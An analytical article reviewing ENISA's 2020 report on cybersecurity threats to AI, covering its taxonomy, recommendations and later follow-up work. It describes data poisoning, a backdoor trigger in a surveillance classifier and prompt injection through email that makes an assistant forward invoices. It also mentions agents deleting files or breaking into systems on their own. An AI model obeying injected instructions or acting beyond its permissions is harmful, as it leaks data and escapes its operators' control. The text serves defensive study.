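# ENISA's 2020 Report on Cybersecurity Threats to Artificial Intelligence

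## What is the report, and why did ENISA write it?

*AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), subtitled *Threat Landscape for Artificial Intelligence*, is a technical report by ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, on the security of artificial intelligence systems. ENISA uses "threat landscape" to mean a structured survey of what needs protection in a field, what could harm it, and who might want to harm it. The report covers the life of a machine-learning system, from choosing its purpose to maintaining it in daily use, and catalogues 74 threats.

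ENISA published the report on 15 December 2020, according to its catalogue page, *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020). Apostolos Malatras and Georgia Dede of ENISA edited the text. In its press announcement, ENISA said the report was for policy makers preparing guidance on secure AI, technical experts assessing the risks of a particular system, and standards bodies. It was meant to give them a baseline, a shared list of problems from which more specific work could start. The motive was partly economic. Juhan Lepassaar, the agency's executive director, said in the same announcement that a common understanding of the threats would be key to the wide deployment and acceptance of AI in Europe.

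### ENISA and the standing of its reports

The EU established ENISA in 2004. Its mandate was temporary until 2019, when the European Parliament and Council's *Cybersecurity Act* made it permanent and brought the agency more staff and money, according to eucrim's *Cybersecurity Act Introduces Cybersecurity Certification and Strengthens EU's Cybersecurity Agency*. The Act makes ENISA a reference point for cybersecurity advice and expertise. Article 5 requires it to advise on EU cybersecurity policy and law, including through preparatory work. Article 9 requires it to analyse emerging technologies and their expected effects on cybersecurity, which is essentially what the 2020 report does for AI. Neither article empowers the agency to impose rules on companies that build or use AI systems.

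The report's legal notice reflects this advisory role. In it, ENISA states that the report gives its own views and interpretations, is for information only, and should not be construed as a legal action of the agency. ENISA also warns that the contents do not necessarily represent the state of the art. Companies have no legal duty to follow the recommendations, which could become binding only if legislators or regulators adopted them. The EU AI Act of 2024 is the obvious place to check whether they did.

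### Who wrote it

Article 20(4) of the Cybersecurity Act allows ENISA's executive director to set up temporary expert groups, and in March 2020 the agency advertised for one on AI. ENISA's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* (2020) limited the group to fifteen members and a term of up to a year, and reserved the posts of chair and secretariat for ENISA staff. ENISA's *Call for Expression of Interest* extended the application deadline to 22 April. MLex's *Enisa inducts AI cybersecurity working group* (2020) gives the group's start date as 10 June, about six months before the report was published.

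Six of the fifteen members came from companies: the insurer AXA, Airbus, Mastercard, the telecoms firms Orange Polska and Post Luxembourg, and the Spanish security firm S2 Grupo. Three came from higher education institutions in Milan, Piraeus and Porto. Four worked for national authorities: Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the Dutch National Cyber Security Center, the Italian Data Protection Authority and Bulgaria's defence ministry. The trade association DigitalEurope and the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung had one member each. None of the six companies mainly built machine-learning models. Their representatives knew AI mostly as users and defenders, though DigitalEurope represents the wider technology industry.

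The report also lists six observers: two departments of the European Commission (DG CONNECT, which handles digital policy, and the Joint Research Centre); the police agency Europol; the European Defence Agency; eu-LISA, which runs the EU's large border and justice databases; and ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications. ENISA had counted seven in its June news item on the group's start. Observers could join discussions if the chair permitted. Under the terms of the call, only members had to declare that they had no conflict of interest.

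ENISA wrote the report, and the group's members gave what the agency calls "feedback, insight and validation". ENISA drew on specifications, white papers and existing literature, and states that it did not try to evaluate the assumptions in those documents. The report is therefore a synthesis of what specialists had written by 2020, with no new experiments or new data on how often attacks happen.

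### The policy setting in 2020

On 19 February 2020, a few weeks before ENISA advertised for experts, the European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation document on how the EU might promote and regulate AI. It concluded that the EU might need a new law specifically on AI. It also discussed dangers that existing product-safety law did not explicitly address, such as cyber threats, loss of connectivity, and risks that appear only after a software update. The Commission suggested that the EU gather better evidence on these dangers and draw on ENISA's experience "for assessing the AI threat landscape".

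That is a single clause in a long document, well short of a formal commission, but ENISA cited the White Paper in its call as one of two reasons for taking up the subject. The other was an item in ENISA's own 2020 work programme on building knowledge of AI security. The December announcement described the finished report as a follow-up to the White Paper's priorities.

The Commission had also convened a High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. In April 2019 the group published guidelines for trustworthy AI with seven requirements, including technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, and transparency. More than 350 organisations then tested the accompanying checklist, according to the Commission. ENISA used the group's description of AI and took from the checklist several properties that a secure AI system should have, such as robustness and explainability.

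The third part of the background was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Article 5 makes security a basic principle of handling such data. ENISA reads this to mean that an organisation without appropriate security measures is processing data unlawfully. Article 32 ties the strength of those measures to the risk to people's rights and freedoms, and Article 25 requires safeguards, such as replacing names with codes, from the design stage on. ENISA also made an argument about incentives, drawing on work by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb on the economics of information security. A firm that treats security purely as an investment will compare its cost with the expected loss, judge an incident unlikely, and put off the spending. That calculation matters less if the law makes security a condition of handling the data at all.

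### Three relations between AI and cybersecurity

ENISA distinguished three meanings of "AI and cybersecurity". The first is cybersecurity *for* AI, which means protecting AI systems themselves, for example against someone who corrupts the data from which a model learns. The second is AI that *supports* cybersecurity, as when a defender uses it to analyse malicious software automatically. The third is malicious use of AI, and ENISA's examples include AI-supported password cracking and the mass creation of fake social media accounts.

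The categories overlap somewhat. ENISA's description of malicious use includes attacks that aim to subvert other AI systems, which also concern the protection of AI. For example, using one model to find inputs that fool another falls under both headings.

The report concentrates on protecting AI. ENISA put this first because, in its words, "secure AI is the foundation for any further work on AI". It had made the same point in the March call, where it said that one must know how to secure AI before considering AI as a security tool. This is a good argument for putting defensive uses second, since a malware detector that attackers can mislead may be worse than none if people rely on it. It is a much weaker argument for putting malicious use second, because criminals don't need to wait for AI to be secure before using it. ENISA did point readers to a report on criminal uses of AI by Europol,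 the security company Trend Micro and the UN crime research institute UNICRI.

ENISA has since turned mainly to the speed at which AI finds and exploits flaws in ordinary software, the chief concern of its July 2026 note on the most capable current models (ENISA, 2026). An unnamed industry representative told the agency that their organisation had gone from about 80 catalogued vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day with frontier AI tools. This is only one organisation's account, but it indicates the scale that now worries the agency. By November the warning had reached the general press, in Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). The 2020 report is a poor guide to this problem, which it excluded from the start. Its own subject is still a concern, though, as the July note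 also mentions model poisoning and compromised AI supply chains.

### How a model learns, and what can go wrong

Machine learning means fitting a system's behaviour to data instead of writing it out rule by rule. To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect old messages that people have labelled as spam (1) or legitimate (0). The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns a message into a score between 0 and 1. During training, a program runs messages through the model, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the gap. One common measure of the gap is the mean squared error, the average of (score − label)² over the examples. The developers then test the model on messages that were not used in training. If the results are good enough, they use the model to score new messages. The parameters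 usually stay fixed until someone retrains the model.

This gives an attacker openings that ordinary software does not have. A spammer can change the filter's behaviour without touching its code by slipping mislabelled messages into the training set, which is called data poisoning. The spammer can also create an adversarial example by rewording a message little by little until the trained filter lets it through.

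The same filter can illustrate some basic terms used to discuss risk. An asset is anything of value that needs protection, such as the training messages, the model, or the staff who maintain it. A threat is something that could harm an asset. The European Parliament and Council define a cyber threat broadly, as any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt systems or adversely affect people, so the term covers a careless employee or a flood in the server room as well as the spammer. A vulnerability is a weakness in one particular system. For example, the filter might retrain every night on user reports that nobody checks.

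ENISA connects these terms with a formula from ISO 27005, a widely used international standard on risk management. Risks emerge when "threats abuse vulnerabilities of assets to generate harm for the organisation". The spammer's false reports are a serious risk to the filter that learns from them every night, but hardly any risk to one that never learns from users. The formula covers harm to the organisation, whereas the GDPR is concerned with harm to the people whose data the system handles. A filter that leaks customers' letters harms those customers but may do its owner very little harm.

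Of the terms in the formula, the report mainly covers assets and threats. ENISA included vulnerabilities in its objectives, but said in a footnote that it had not explored them extensively because they depend on the specific use of a system. Readers who want to assess the risk to a real system still have to identify its vulnerabilities.

Security specialists usually classify harm by the property it damages. Confidentiality means that private information, such as the letters in the filter's training set, stays hidden from people with no right to see it. Integrity means that data and systems stay correct, and the spammer's false labels damage it. Availability means that a system works when it is needed, as the filter must when mail arrives. ENISA starts from these three properties and derives effects on others. For instance, safety may suffer whenever integrity or availability does.

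### What the report leaves out

The report's scope is fairly narrow, and ENISA states most of its limits. It covers machine learning far more than other kinds of AI, such as systems that reason from hand-written rules, because most AI systems in use were based on machine learning. ENISA promised to cover the rest in future work. The report is also not specific to any sector, so a hospital and a car maker can both use the catalogue, but neither will find an estimate of how likely a threat is in its own field or how much damage it would do.

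The High-Level Expert Group was responsible for ethics. ENISA mentions the GDPR as background and as a reason to care about security, but states that the report does not address compliance with it.

Most AI systems run on rented cloud computers and receive data from networks and sensors, all of which an attacker can also target. ENISA covers these only briefly and refers readers to its separate threat landscapes, which it says a comprehensive risk assessment should use alongside this one. In a footnote to the lifecycle chapter, ENISA also assumes that the sources of an AI system's data are already secure. This keeps the subject manageable, but it is awkward in a report on machine learning, where poisoning can begin at the source, before the data reaches the developer.

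## How does the report map an AI system and the threats to it?

ENISA built its catalogue by threat modelling, a common practice in software security in which analysts describe a system, list what could go wrong with it and decide which problems matter most. ENISA's version has five steps:

1. Set objectives: decide which security properties the system should have.
2. Survey the system: map its components, their interactions and the outside systems they depend on.
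3. Identify assets: pick out the parts that need protection.
4. Identify threats: ask what could happen to each asset that would make the system miss its objectives.
5. Identify vulnerabilities: find out, usually from known attacks, whether the system is actually open to those threats.

The objectives are confidentiality, integrity, availability and ten other security properties that ENISA derives from them. To find threats, ENISA examined the assets individually and in groups for failure modes, the ways an asset can stop working as it should.

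ENISA carried out the first four steps for AI in general and left most of the fifth to later work. Its updated threat landscape for 5G networks (ENISA, 2020), published one day before the AI report, includes a vulnerability assessment. ENISA could go further there because 5G networks follow a standardised architecture, while an AI system can be anything from a spam filter to a driverless car.

Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, show what the fifth step adds. Damiani had been a member of ENISA's working group, and the paper applies almost the same five steps to a real system that predicts hardware failures at solar power plants. An attacker could corrupt the system's training data by injecting false sensor readings or changing the labels on real ones. The devices that collect the readings also sign them, so the analysts could rule out injected readings.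 The company adds the labels later, on its own platform, and the signatures don't protect the labels, which remained a weak point. ENISA's catalogue lists both kinds of manipulation, but identifying which one threatens this system requires knowing how its data moves.

### The twelve stages

The survey in step two is a lifecycle with twelve stages. Suppose a company wants software that raises an alarm when it detects an armed person in a surveillance camera's feed.

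The work begins with *business goal definition*, when the company decides what question the model must answer, what data this requires and how to measure success.

The next four stages prepare the data. During *data ingestion* the company collects images, either as a continuous stream or in batches, and applies its access and privacy rules. In *data exploration* its staff examine the data, including any gaps and odd distributions. *Data pre-processing* cleans the images, converts them into a consistent numerical form and attaches labels such as "armed" or "policeman". Developers often enlarge the data set at this stage by adding rotated or blurred copies, which is called data augmentation. *Feature selection* then discards the parts of the data that contribute little, although many modern systems skip it and give the model the full input.

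Four more stages produce the model. In *model selection* the developers choose a type of model and a training method. In *model training* they adjust the parameters to fit the labelled images, holding some back, perhaps 20%, for testing. In *model tuning* they set the hyper-parameters, settings that the model cannot learn from the data, such as how many images it processes between adjustments. They need a separate validation set for this. In *transfer learning* the company takes a model that someone else has trained and trains it further on its own images, which helps when it has only a few.

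In *model deployment*, the company connects the model to the live camera. In *model maintenance*, it checks whether the model still matches real conditions. The company may have to retrain the model if a new regulation abruptly changes what a label should mean or if a sensor slowly degrades. Finally, in *business understanding*, the company assesses whether the system is worth its cost, which ENISA wants companies to do both before and after deployment.

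Some of the twelve stages overlap. ENISA acknowledges that tuning is usually part of training and that transfer learning is often just the starting point for training. ENISA's introduction to the lifecycle mentions disposal, but none of the stages covers it, even though an old training set or a retired model can still reveal private information.

### The six groups of assets

Annex A lists 72 assets, each with a definition and the stages it belongs to. Ten are data sets, such as the raw images, the labelled images and the validation set. Eleven concern the model, including its parameters and performance. Eight are "actors", from data scientists to cloud providers and end users. Thirteen are processes, such as labelling and storage. The largest group, environment and tools, has sixteen, including software libraries, cloud services and processors. The remaining fourteen are "artefacts", a mix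 of documents and structures such as test cases, data governance policies and the lists that control who may read or change a file. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) provides a drawing symbol for each of ENISA's assets and gives the same total.

The mapping's breadth is useful because a security team that thinks only about the model may forget the access list that determines who can add training images, and an attacker may find that list an easier target. But some entries are hard to tell apart. "Model parameters" and "training parameters" have separate definitions, though both describe the internal values that training adjusts. ENISA calls the mapping of assets an ongoing task that will need time to mature.

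### The eight categories of threat

ENISA already had a general threat taxonomy, which it made public around January 2016. It had compiled the taxonomy mostly from existing catalogues and used it internally to collect and sort information on threats. The AI report keeps eight of the taxonomy's nine headings and drops the one for damage to or loss of IT assets, which covered threats such as lost devices and leaked information.

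| Category | Entries in Annex B | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nefarious activity or abuse | 39 | An attacker adds false examples to the training data |
| Unintentional damage | 19 | Developers train on data that does not represent the population |
| Failures or malfunctions | 15 | The system lacks the computing power it needs |
| Legal | 9 | A data supplier breaks data protection law |
| Eavesdropping, interception or hijacking | 5 | Someone steals data while it is in transit |
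| Physical attacks | 5 | A saboteur damages the hardware that hosts the model |
| Outages | 2 | A network failure delays the system's decisions |
| Disasters | 2 | A flood destroys the servers |

Many of the deliberate attacks apply only to machine learning. One targets the validation set. Developers often stop training when the model's error on this set starts to rise, since that suggests the model is memorising its training examples instead of learning a general pattern. An attacker who tampers with the set can cause a false rise and end training too early. Mauri and Damiani note that altering a single item may be enough.

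In another attack, someone adds so many random examples to the training set that no model trained on it can produce meaningful results. ENISA classes this as a loss of availability, even though the servers keep running. This makes sense under Mauri and Damiani's definition, in which a machine-learning model is available if it computes useful outputs that are clearly distinguishable from random noise. ENISA's report doesn't define confidentiality, integrity and availability for machine learning, so readers have to work out the reasoning for themselves.

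The accidental threats include selection bias. The camera company might collect a million images, all taken in daylight, and end up with a model that fails at night. ENISA points out that a large data set is not necessarily representative, and that nobody can judge whether it is without knowing the target population and the purpose of the data. The failures include missing documentation. If developers don't record why they chose certain settings, their successors will find it harder to trace an error.

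ENISA gives the total as 74 threats without explaining how it reached that number, but Annex B has 96 entries with 72 distinct names. There are more entries than names because 21 names appear under more than one category. ENISA's reason for repeating them is that the same thing can happen by accident or by design. This is sensible because an employee who mislabels images by mistake and a saboteur who does it deliberately can produce the same faulty model, but a company needs quality checks to catch mistakes and access controls to prevent sabotage.

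ENISA often copied descriptions from one category to another without adapting them. "Label manipulation or weak labelling" appears three times, and its entry under failures repeats the one under abuse word for word, including a passage about adversaries who choose the most vulnerable labels. The listed harms also vary for no apparent reason. ENISA lists availability and integrity as affected when the cause of wrong labels is malicious, only availability when it is accidental, and confidentiality and integrity when it is a malfunction. It's hard to see why a malfunction would threaten confidentiality when a malicious attack does not.

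Other entries barely belong in a catalogue of security threats. One is vendor lock-in, where a company depends on a single supplier and has no realistic alternative. ENISA says this might not be a cybersecurity threat but includes it because the lack of a backup could interrupt operations, which is at least a question of availability. The case for including "compromising AI application viability" is weaker, because it refers to a company's failure to understand what AI is and how to succeed with it commercially.

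### Attackers and the missing ranking

ENISA describes seven types of attacker:

- Cybercriminals want money, and might break into a chatbot to steal credit card data.
- Insiders, such as employees and contractors, may sabotage a data set on purpose or corrupt it by mistake.
- States and the groups they sponsor look for weaknesses in AI systems in order to spy or cause harm.
- Terrorists might take over driverless cars to use them as weapons.
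- Hacktivists act from ideology, and might attack an AI system to publicise its dangers.
- Script kiddies are unskilled attackers who run programs that others have written.
- Competitors may attack a rival to gain market share.

Annex B has no column for attackers, so readers must match them to threats themselves. The column for affected assets adds to the confusion. For the insider threat, in which designers or developers deliberately leak data and models, it lists only "actors", meaning the people responsible for the leak, and omits the data and models.

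The report also doesn't rank attackers or threats. ENISA explains in a footnote that AI systems and their uses are too varied for a general ranking of attackers, and it leaves the likelihood and impact of threats to future studies of particular sectors. This reasoning is sound. Mauri and Damiani scored the threats to their solar power system from 1 to 10 for potential damage, reproducibility, ease of exploitation, number of affected users and ease of discovery. Tampering with the training data scored 7, 2, 6, 2 and 5, an average of 4.4. Tampering with the trained model averaged 5.2. These scores depend on details such as where the company adds its labels, and they would mean little for a hospital. Even with those details, all the threats they scored were rated "medium risk", and Mauri and Damiani warn that the scoring method is subjective.

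ENISA could still have ranked threats for a few sample systems. Its stated objectives included identifying assets through selected use cases and describing a representative set of attack scenarios, but the catalogue contains only a few brief scenarios. This partly supports the complaint in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) that ENISA's landscape "remains descriptive rather than operational".

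Software can make up for part of this. von der Assen and colleagues built a tool that reads a diagram of an AI system and suggests threats from ENISA's catalogue and two others. They asked seven people with no cybersecurity background to use it on a healthcare platform that four experts had already analysed. Four of the seven found all the relevant threats, including a pharmacist who knew little about AI. Users still had to discard less relevant suggestions themselves, and the experiment was too small to show how much ENISA's list contributed to their success.

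### The camera and the "policeman" pattern

One of the few scenarios in the catalogue concerns a classifier connected to a surveillance camera. An attacker slips an image into its training data that contains a certain pattern of pixels and is labelled "policeman". The model learns to associate the pattern with the label. The company tests the model on ordinary images without the pattern, so it finds nothing wrong. After deployment, the attacker puts on a T-shirt with the pattern and walks past the camera holding a gun, and no alarm sounds. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the chosen trigger is present.

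In ENISA's scheme the case looks like this:

- **Stage:** the false label enters during data pre-processing, where Annex A places labelled data. It takes effect in model training and shows only after deployment.
- **Asset:** the labelled training images, which belong to the data group.
- **Possible attacker:** ENISA does not name one. A malicious insider who handles the labels would fit, as would a criminal or terrorist with access to the images.
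- **Threat:** "backdoor/insert attacks on training datasets", under nefarious activity or abuse.
- **Security property:** integrity.

An analyst could also have filed the T-shirt attack under data poisoning, manipulation of labelled data, or label manipulation. For the backdoor, ENISA lists data as the only affected asset and integrity as the only property at risk. For data poisoning, it lists processes, tools and the model as affected, and integrity and availability as at risk. It leaves data out of the affected assets, although poisoning consists of corrupting data. Two competent analysts could therefore follow the catalogue and describe the same attack differently.

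The attacker might also have planted the image with an outside supplier. ENISA's footnote on secure data sources would rule this out, but Annex B has an entry for compromised data brokers and providers that explicitly includes poisoning, so ENISA evidently did not keep to its own assumption. Anyone using the catalogue would do better to ignore the footnote, since bought-in data is an obvious source of backdoors.

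Whether a company is exposed depends on who can add images, whether anyone checks the labels and whether the company can trace each image to its source. These questions belong to the fifth step.

### The ten derived properties

Annex B records only effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the ten other properties, ENISA provides rules:

| Property that may suffer | What must be affected |
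|---|---|
| Authenticity, non-repudiation, accountability | Integrity |
| Safety | Integrity or availability |
| Transparency, explainability, personal data protection | Confidentiality, integrity or availability |
| Authorization | Confidentiality and integrity |
| Robustness | Availability and integrity |
| Trustworthiness | Confidentiality, integrity and availability |

Non-repudiation means that nobody can later deny an action or a result, and authorization means that only permitted people can carry out an operation. Robustness is roughly the ability to keep working correctly under attack or in unusual conditions.

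Some of the rules suit the camera well. Safety suffers because an armed person gets past, and authenticity suffers because the label is not genuine. Other rules fit poorly. For example, ENISA links integrity to personal data protection because bad data can lead a system to misclassify people and deny them services or rights, but here the only person misclassified is the attacker, who benefits.

The result also depends on what "and" means in the last three rules. If every listed property must be affected, the backdoor harms seven of the ten. Robustness is not among the seven, because ENISA's entry for the attack does not mention availability. That reading must be wrong, since a model that a printed T-shirt can switch off is not robust. If any one of the listed properties is enough, the backdoor harms all ten.

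On that second reading, every other threat to integrity would have the same set of derived effects, and integrity appears in 60 of the 96 entries, nearly two thirds of the catalogue. The rules can't distinguish threats much better on any reading, because their three inputs allow at most seven combinations of harm. They also imply, oddly, that a flood that knocks out the servers affects explainability because it affects availability.

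Mauri and Damiani were more selective, asking which properties each asset needs to do its job. Labelled data needs integrity and authenticity, while model parameters need confidentiality, availability and authorization. For the camera company, this would suggest checking where its labels come from and limiting who can query or copy its model.

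## What did the report recommend, and what came of it?

The closing chapter of the 2020 report fills about a page and a half. In it, ENISA made six main recommendations:

- a "toolbox" of concrete protective measures against the threats in the catalogue
- risk assessments for particular sectors, built on methods and good practices that all sectors share
- more research, especially on explainability, new defences and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified
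- security for the AI supply chain, the outside data, models, software, hardware and services on which an AI system depends
- partnerships between public bodies and companies, and expert groups that bring several disciplines together
- an EU "ecosystem" for secure and trustworthy AI that includes the whole supply chain

Few people would object to these recommendations, partly because ENISA rarely said who should carry them out. It wrote that "an AI toolbox should be developed" but named no developer, budget or date. It gave a definite job only to law enforcement, which it asked to predict how people would misuse AI, a subject the report otherwise leaves aside. ENISA also cited its own expert group as an example of a good one.

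In an earlier chapter, ENISA also raised the specific idea of security certification, which it thought could spare managers the difficult choice between accepting a risk and paying to reduce it.

The recommendations were so vague that it is hard to say whether anyone followed them. ENISA later did work that fits most of them, but they were broad enough to fit almost any work on AI security.

### From threats to protective measures

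ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) is the closest thing to a toolbox. ENISA started with the threats listed in the 2020 threat landscape, added others from a review of more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security, and consulted the same working group. It then linked each threat to vulnerabilities and each vulnerability to controls (measures that reduce a risk), work it had mostly postponed in 2020.

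ENISA cut the list to six threats:

- **Evasion:** an attacker uses adversarial examples to fool a trained model.
- **Oracle attacks:** an attacker sends the model many chosen inputs and learns about its workings or its training data from the answers.
- **Poisoning:** an attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself.
- **Disclosure:** the model or its data leaks.
- **Compromised components:** an attacker tampers with something the developers use, such as an open-source library.
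- **Failure or malfunction:** the application stops working properly.

These include seven sub-threats. One is denial of service through a "sponge example", an input that makes the model compute for so long that it may become unavailable to other users.

Six headings are much easier to work with than 96 entries, but the shorter list covers less. ENISA left out threats to the supporting infrastructure, such as the floods and network failures listed in the 2020 report. It reprinted the twelve-stage lifecycle but then used a simpler ten-stage version without business stages or a separate stage for transfer learning.

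The study lists 37 controls. Twenty-one are ordinary security measures, such as limiting access rights, keeping documentation and including the system in the company's incident response plans. The other 16 are specific to machine learning. ENISA included both kinds because an attacker can also break into a machine-learning system by ordinary means.

The "policeman" backdoor in the surveillance camera shows how much the 2021 study adds to the 2020 catalogue. The catalogue names and categorises the attack, while the study lists weaknesses that would allow it, including uncontrolled data, unreliable sources of labels and no check for poisoned samples. Following the study's suggestions, the camera company could find out who labelled the images, remove suspicious ones before training, and test the finished model for poisoning.

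For the last of these, ENISA cites STRIP. The tester disturbs an image, for example by laying other pictures over it, and watches how much the model's output changes. It should change a lot for an ordinary image, but if the image contains the trigger, the output tends to stay "policeman" whatever else is in the picture. ENISA warns that STRIP can be very slow and may be infeasible for large data sets. ENISA also recommends running the test before the model goes into use, but the company is unlikely to have any images containing the trigger at that stage, so STRIP seems better suited to checking the live feed.

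Another control is to enlarge the training set, which dilutes the effect of poisoned examples. ENISA says this helps more against attacks that make a model generally worse than against backdoors. A company that relied on it could still be vulnerable to a backdoor.

Some of the controls have drawbacks. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a model's output, which protects the training data but can greatly reduce performance. Explainable models help people understand a decision, but ENISA notes that they can also make it easier to build adversarial examples. A company can show users only the model's final answer, without its confidence scores, but an attacker may get around this by sending more queries.

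ENISA said that the controls specific to machine learning "are not validated in depth", that no standard describes how to implement them, and that researchers should create benchmarks to measure their effectiveness. A company could therefore use the study to find controls to try, but not to determine how much protection they would give. As a next step, ENISA proposed looking at specific uses and carrying out targeted risk assessments, as it had in 2020.

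### Sector studies and the wider lifecycle

ENISA had already begun work on one sector, autonomous driving. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, written with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes where driverless cars use AI, surveys the literature on the security of those functions and makes recommendations. It was published on 11 February 2021, eight weeks after the 2020 report, so the two bodies must already have been working on it, and it can't be a response to the report's recommendation on sectors.

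ENISA released four more reports on AI in June 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published ENISA reports on AI cybersecurity*. Two were case studies of security and privacy, one in forecasting electricity demand and the other in diagnosis from medical images. These two are the clearest follow-up to the call for work on particular sectors. ENISA also returned to research needs, calling for test beds in which to study AI-based security tools, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, ENISA recommends more testing and collaboration to limit cybersecurity risks*. That recommendation concerns using AI for defense more than protecting AI itself.

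ENISA's *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (2023) was the most general of the four. Its layers cover ordinary cybersecurity, then measures specific to AI, then measures for a particular sector. ENISA had proposed essentially the same arrangement in 2020, with a common base and sector work on top.

The framework's summary, reposted in CISO2CISO's *A multilayer framework for cybersecurity practices for AI*, contains the criticism that earlier studies "do not fully cover the entire AI life cycle", from concept to decommissioning, or the associated infrastructure and all parts of the supply chain. This also applies to ENISA's own work, since the 2020 lifecycle has no stage for disposal and the 2021 study excludes infrastructure. The Commission had also asked ENISA to help identify practices that went beyond machine learning, to which ENISA had limited itself in 2020.

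The framework was meant to guide national authorities and companies through existing knowledge and show them what was missing. That is useful for organising a security programme, but an engineer deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to deploy needs something more specific.

Progress on certification was slower. In *AI and Cybersecurity*, a set of slides dated January 2025, Pascu (2025) announced an ENISA study of certification strategies for AI, planned for the first quarter of that year. She listed systems that retrain or learn continuously among the challenges. These are hard to certify because a certificate describes the system that someone tested, and retraining may change how the system behaves.

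In 2020 ENISA said that standards bodies had not yet widely studied AI security, and it praised a group at ETSI for working on it. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that ETSI has since issued EN 304 223, a European standard with baseline security requirements for AI systems. The ETSI group existed before ENISA's report, so the praise isn't evidence that ENISA brought about the standard.

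### Use by researchers and rival classifications

Researchers outside ENISA have used the 2020 report mainly as a basis for their own methods, such as Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI threat modelling method and a software tool by von der Assen and colleagues. The tool is better evidence of independent interest, because Damiani had helped ENISA with the report. Both teams had to add something of their own to make the report's catalogue usable.

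Two American classifications now compete with ENISA's, one from NIST, the US standards agency, and the other from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. In 2020 ENISA took some of its terms from early versions of both, NIST's draft glossary and MITRE's matrix of attacks on machine learning. NIST's 2025 edition sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and has a separate part on generative AI. MITRE's matrix became ATLAS, which groups attack techniques by their purpose in an attack and illustrates them with case studies.

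For deliberate attacks, these two are better places to start today. They help less with accidents, because both are about adversaries. ENISA filed 47 of its 96 entries under unintentional damage, failures, outages, disasters and legal problems. A hospital that wants to know everything that could go wrong with a diagnostic model would still find risks in ENISA's list that it would not find in the other two, such as unrepresentative data or a cloud provider's breakdown.

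### Threats missing from the 2020 list

The report's most serious omission is prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it has no reliable way to keep them apart. Anyone who can write some of that material can therefore try to insert an instruction. For example, if a company uses an AI assistant to summarise its incoming email, an attacker can send a message that tells the assistant to forward last month's invoices. If the assistant follows the instruction, the attacker gets the invoices without breaking into any system.

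The term only came into use in 2022, so ENISA can hardly be blamed for leaving it out. But anyone using the catalogue now has to file the attack somewhere, and none of the existing entries fits well:

- **"Adversarial examples"** is the nearest, because the attacker manipulates what a trained model receives. ENISA defines these as changes that the human eye can't perceive, though, and an injected instruction may be in plain English. The entry also lists only integrity and availability as at risk, while the theft of invoices is a loss of confidentiality.
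- **"ML model integrity manipulation"** covers outputs that do not come from the model's own parameters, or that are overtly biased or useless. The assistant's model produces its output in the normal way, and the output is very useful to the attacker.
- **"Data theft"** describes the result, but ENISA has in mind someone who intercepts data in transit or gets at it in storage. An analyst who chose this entry might recommend encryption, which does nothing if the assistant is allowed to read the mail.

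An analyst could combine the first and third entries to identify roughly the right harms. They would still have to work out a defence themselves, such as requiring a person to approve any message the assistant sends outside the company.

The list of attackers also omits AI agents, which are programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions by itself, such as running commands or using a browser. All seven types on the list are people or organisations. An agent might delete files or send data to the wrong place during an ordinary task, with no attacker involved.

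Of ENISA's categories, the insider who causes harm by accident can be extended furthest, because insiders are dangerous for their access to the company's networks, and an AI agent may have that access too. Among the threats, "misconfiguration or mishandling of AI system" would cover developers who gave the agent too many permissions. ENISA uses "elevation-of-privilege" to mean exploiting a model to learn its parameter values or to find out whether certain data was in its training set, so that threat fits less well than its name suggests.

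An agent that breaks into another organisation's systems on its own initiative is harder to fit into the catalogue's types of attacker. It is not an insider at the victim organisation, and its owner may not be a criminal, state or competitor that wants to attack. The catalogue needs a new type of attacker to cover this case.

### What ENISA's advisers asked for in 2025

In June 2025 the ENISA Advisory Group, a standing panel of outside experts, gave a non-binding opinion on what the agency should do about AI. *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) adopts the 2020 report's three relations between AI and cybersecurity and, like ENISA, concentrates on protecting AI. It names prompt injection among the weaknesses that need special attention.

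ENISA's 2020 report recommended a practical guide to securing AI systems, a risk management toolbox and a library of use cases. It also recommended a simple worksheet for small firms, which often have no risk management policy.

Other requests went beyond the 2020 recommendations. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues wanted minimum security standards for each type of AI system, organisation and application. They also wanted numerical measures of security, with benchmarks to test systems against them. The examples they drew on included Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, and the EU's aviation safety agency. They suggested that, like the agency, a regulator might order changes to an AI system already in use or keep it off the market until it was fixed. They also proposed standard contract clauses for public buyers and a procedure for reporting vulnerabilities in AI.

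The paper cites the 2020 report but does not discuss the 37 controls or the multilayer framework, so it does not evaluate either. Still, its request for baselines and metrics points to what those documents lack. A small company cannot tell from a list of 37 controls which five are essential, and ENISA itself said in 2021 that nobody had proper benchmarks for the measures specific to machine learning.

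The group also thought the agency's approach was part of the problem. It wrote that adding activities to a work programme would not solve it, and that ENISA needed the skills, capabilities and strategy for the task. This criticism is reasonable, given that the record since 2020 consists largely of separate studies.

### The turn towards AI as an attacker's tool

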